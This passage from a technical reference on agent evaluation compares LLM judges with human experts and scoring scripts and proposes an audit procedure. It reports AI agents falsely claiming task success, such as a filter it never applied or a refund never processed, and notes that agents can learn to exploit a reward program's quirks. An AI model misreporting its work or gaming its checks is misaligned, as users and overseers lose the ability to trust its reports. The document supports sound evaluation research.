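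Judge errors and relabeller omissions are separate problems. The judge's 9% false-negative rate covers only the goals it evaluated. If the relabeller never writes "slice a yellow potato", the judge never evaluates that goal, and a test drawn from the agent's own list won't include it. LMA3's records can therefore list skills the agent lacks and omit skills it has.

The oracle search is also a generous test. It shows that the agent has a suitable sequence somewhere in its memory, not that the agent would choose it when asked. The goals overlap too, since frying a red apple presumably also achieves "cook the red apple". The test is too easy to distinguish between the four versions of LMA3. Even the version without the goal generator or the abstract examples reached 98%, and Colas and colleagues don't report how an agent acting at random would have done.

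The recipe is the only hard goal, but an agent that achieves everything else still scores 68 out of 69, or 98.6%. Recipe completion is therefore more informative than the average score. Only two of the five runs of the full system had a sequence that completed the recipe, compared with three of the five runs without the abstract examples.

### How reliable are language-model judges?

Few environments have a program that can check every goal, so most studies of web and phone agents use a language model for at least some of the grading. In AgentRewardBench, which covers 351 tasks from five benchmarks, even the best judge was wrong about roughly three in ten of the attempts it accepted. Lù and colleagues also show how such errors affect the agents' scores.

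The table shows the success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scoring scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's scores are 5 to 19 points too high, and the scripts' scores are 4 to 24 points too low. Both rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts scored Qwen2.5-VL nine points lower. But on WorkArena++, a set of office-software tasks, the judge scored two of the four agents lower than the experts did.

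Lù and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the basket, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent claimed to have applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim. These look like the agreement bias that Andrade and colleagues describe. The scripts made the opposite mistake, as when one checked for the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly.

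Those judges date from early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compares 30 newer combinations of model and judging method on 931 attempts by phone agents. Each combination judged between 76% and 91% of the attempts correctly. The table shows four of the 30, with LMA3's judge for comparison, and its last two columns apply the formula above. All the figures for the phone judges, including both error rates, were calculated for this reference from the paper's published results.

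| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | A true 10% reads as | A true 90% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with screenshots, Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| AgentRewardBench's method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 13% | 20% | 80% |
| SPA-Bench's method, Qwen2.5-VL | 40% | 2% | 46% | 92% |
| A3's method (checking sub-goals), GPT-5-mini | 6% | 36% | 12% | 58% |
| LMA3's judge | 9% | 9% | 17% | 83% |

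The judge in the first row is the most accurate of the 30, but it would still more than double the score of an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. The third and fourth judges have similar accuracy (80% and 78%), but one accepts far too many trajectories and the other far too few. A developer who knows only a judge's accuracy therefore can't tell whether its scores will be too high or too low.

The same study trained a small phone agent with rewards from different judges and then scored it with a program. On the easier tasks, the agent reached 45.4% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen2.5-VL. It reached 54.6% when the program gave the rewards, but the study treats this as an upper limit because the same program was used for training and testing. Even an accurate program can inflate a score if the agent learns to exploit the program's quirks.

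Researchers disagree about whether the model or the method matters more for building a better judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges* found that a simple prompt did about as well as elaborate methods. When the two weakest methods were left out, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%. But *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that its own method agreed with people much more than two older methods did. On two sets of human labels, it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and 0.58, compared with 0.44 and 0.26 for the better of the older methods, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving the older methods a stronger model, GPT-5.2, helped only modestly. Both results could be right if a good model helps little when the method is poor, but matters more once the method is reasonable.

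Breaking a task into specific criteria seems to help judges. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria across 100 phone-agent attempts. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge agreed with people in 89% of 128 attempts about whether the agent had succeeded. Its mistakes on individual criteria were fairly evenly split, with 79 too lenient and 69 too strict. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an error on one criterion can change the verdict on the whole task.

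Judges do much worse when the agent wrongly claims to have finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service attempts in which a program had checked the final state of the database. In the airline and retail tasks, just under half of the failures ended with a false claim of success, such as "your refund has been processed". Five judges tried to tell these cases from real successes. Even with the full task specification, no judge had more than a 65% chance of finding a random false claim more suspicious than a random real success, where guessing would give 50%. Confident closing words made the judges more likely to consider a task complete, whether or not it was.

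Advani also reports 54% on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, but this figure is weaker evidence. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, but they were scored on separating failures that the agent reported as successes from failures that it admitted. A perfect judge would answer "no" in both cases and so would score about 50%.

In some of these cases, the necessary evidence is stored on the device and doesn't appear on the screen. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) can read data that apps have stored. In one case, the agent was asked to record one video but recorded three clips. Two other judges accepted the attempt, but the phone's media store showed the extra clips. In another, the playback database confirmed a success that both other judges had rejected. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such a check changes the verdict.

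### A test procedure

The evidence above suggests the following procedure for testing an agent that has trained on hindsight goals.

1. Fix the goals before the attempt, and write down what would count as failure. An agent that sets its own goals has no single correct test, so use two lists. One should contain goals that people care about, written by hand. The other should be a sample of the agent's own goals, after grouping the rewordings. Change the starting position of some objects if the agent is supposed to do more than replay a sequence.
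2. Check the result with a program wherever possible, and have it read the state of the environment instead of the agent's final message. People should review some of the program's rejections, because AgentRewardBench's scripts recognised only 56% of the successes that experts found.
3. For the remaining goals, use a judge that played no part in labelling or training, preferably one from another model family. Require it to cite an observation for each part of the goal.
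4. Ask people to label a sample of attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include attempts that the judge rejected, since checking only the accepted ones can't reveal how many successes it missed. Take extra samples from rare goals, where false labels are most likely to outnumber true ones, and then weight the results so that these goals don't count too heavily in the average.
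5. Measure the judge's error rates again for each new version of the agent. Publish both rates, the number of human labels behind each, and the success rate before and after correction.

The example below, with invented figures, shows why the fourth step concentrates on rare goals. The corrected rates were calculated for this reference.

| | Common goals | Rare goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
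| Share of test attempts | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 75% | 45% | 69% |
| Successes accepted by the judge | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Failures accepted by the judge | 5% | 40% | – |
| Corrected success rate | 82% | 10% | 68% |

The overall score hardly changes, because the judge's errors on common and rare goals nearly cancel out. But the agent's success rate on rare goals falls from 45% to 10%. An audit that samples attempts at random would use only a fifth of its labels on those goals and might easily miss the drop.

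A small audit can also miss errors that matter. If people label 30 failed attempts at rare goals and the judge correctly rejects all 30, its false-positive rate could still be about 10% (calculated for this reference). At that rate, if the agent achieves a goal 5% of the time, most of the accepted attempts would be failures.
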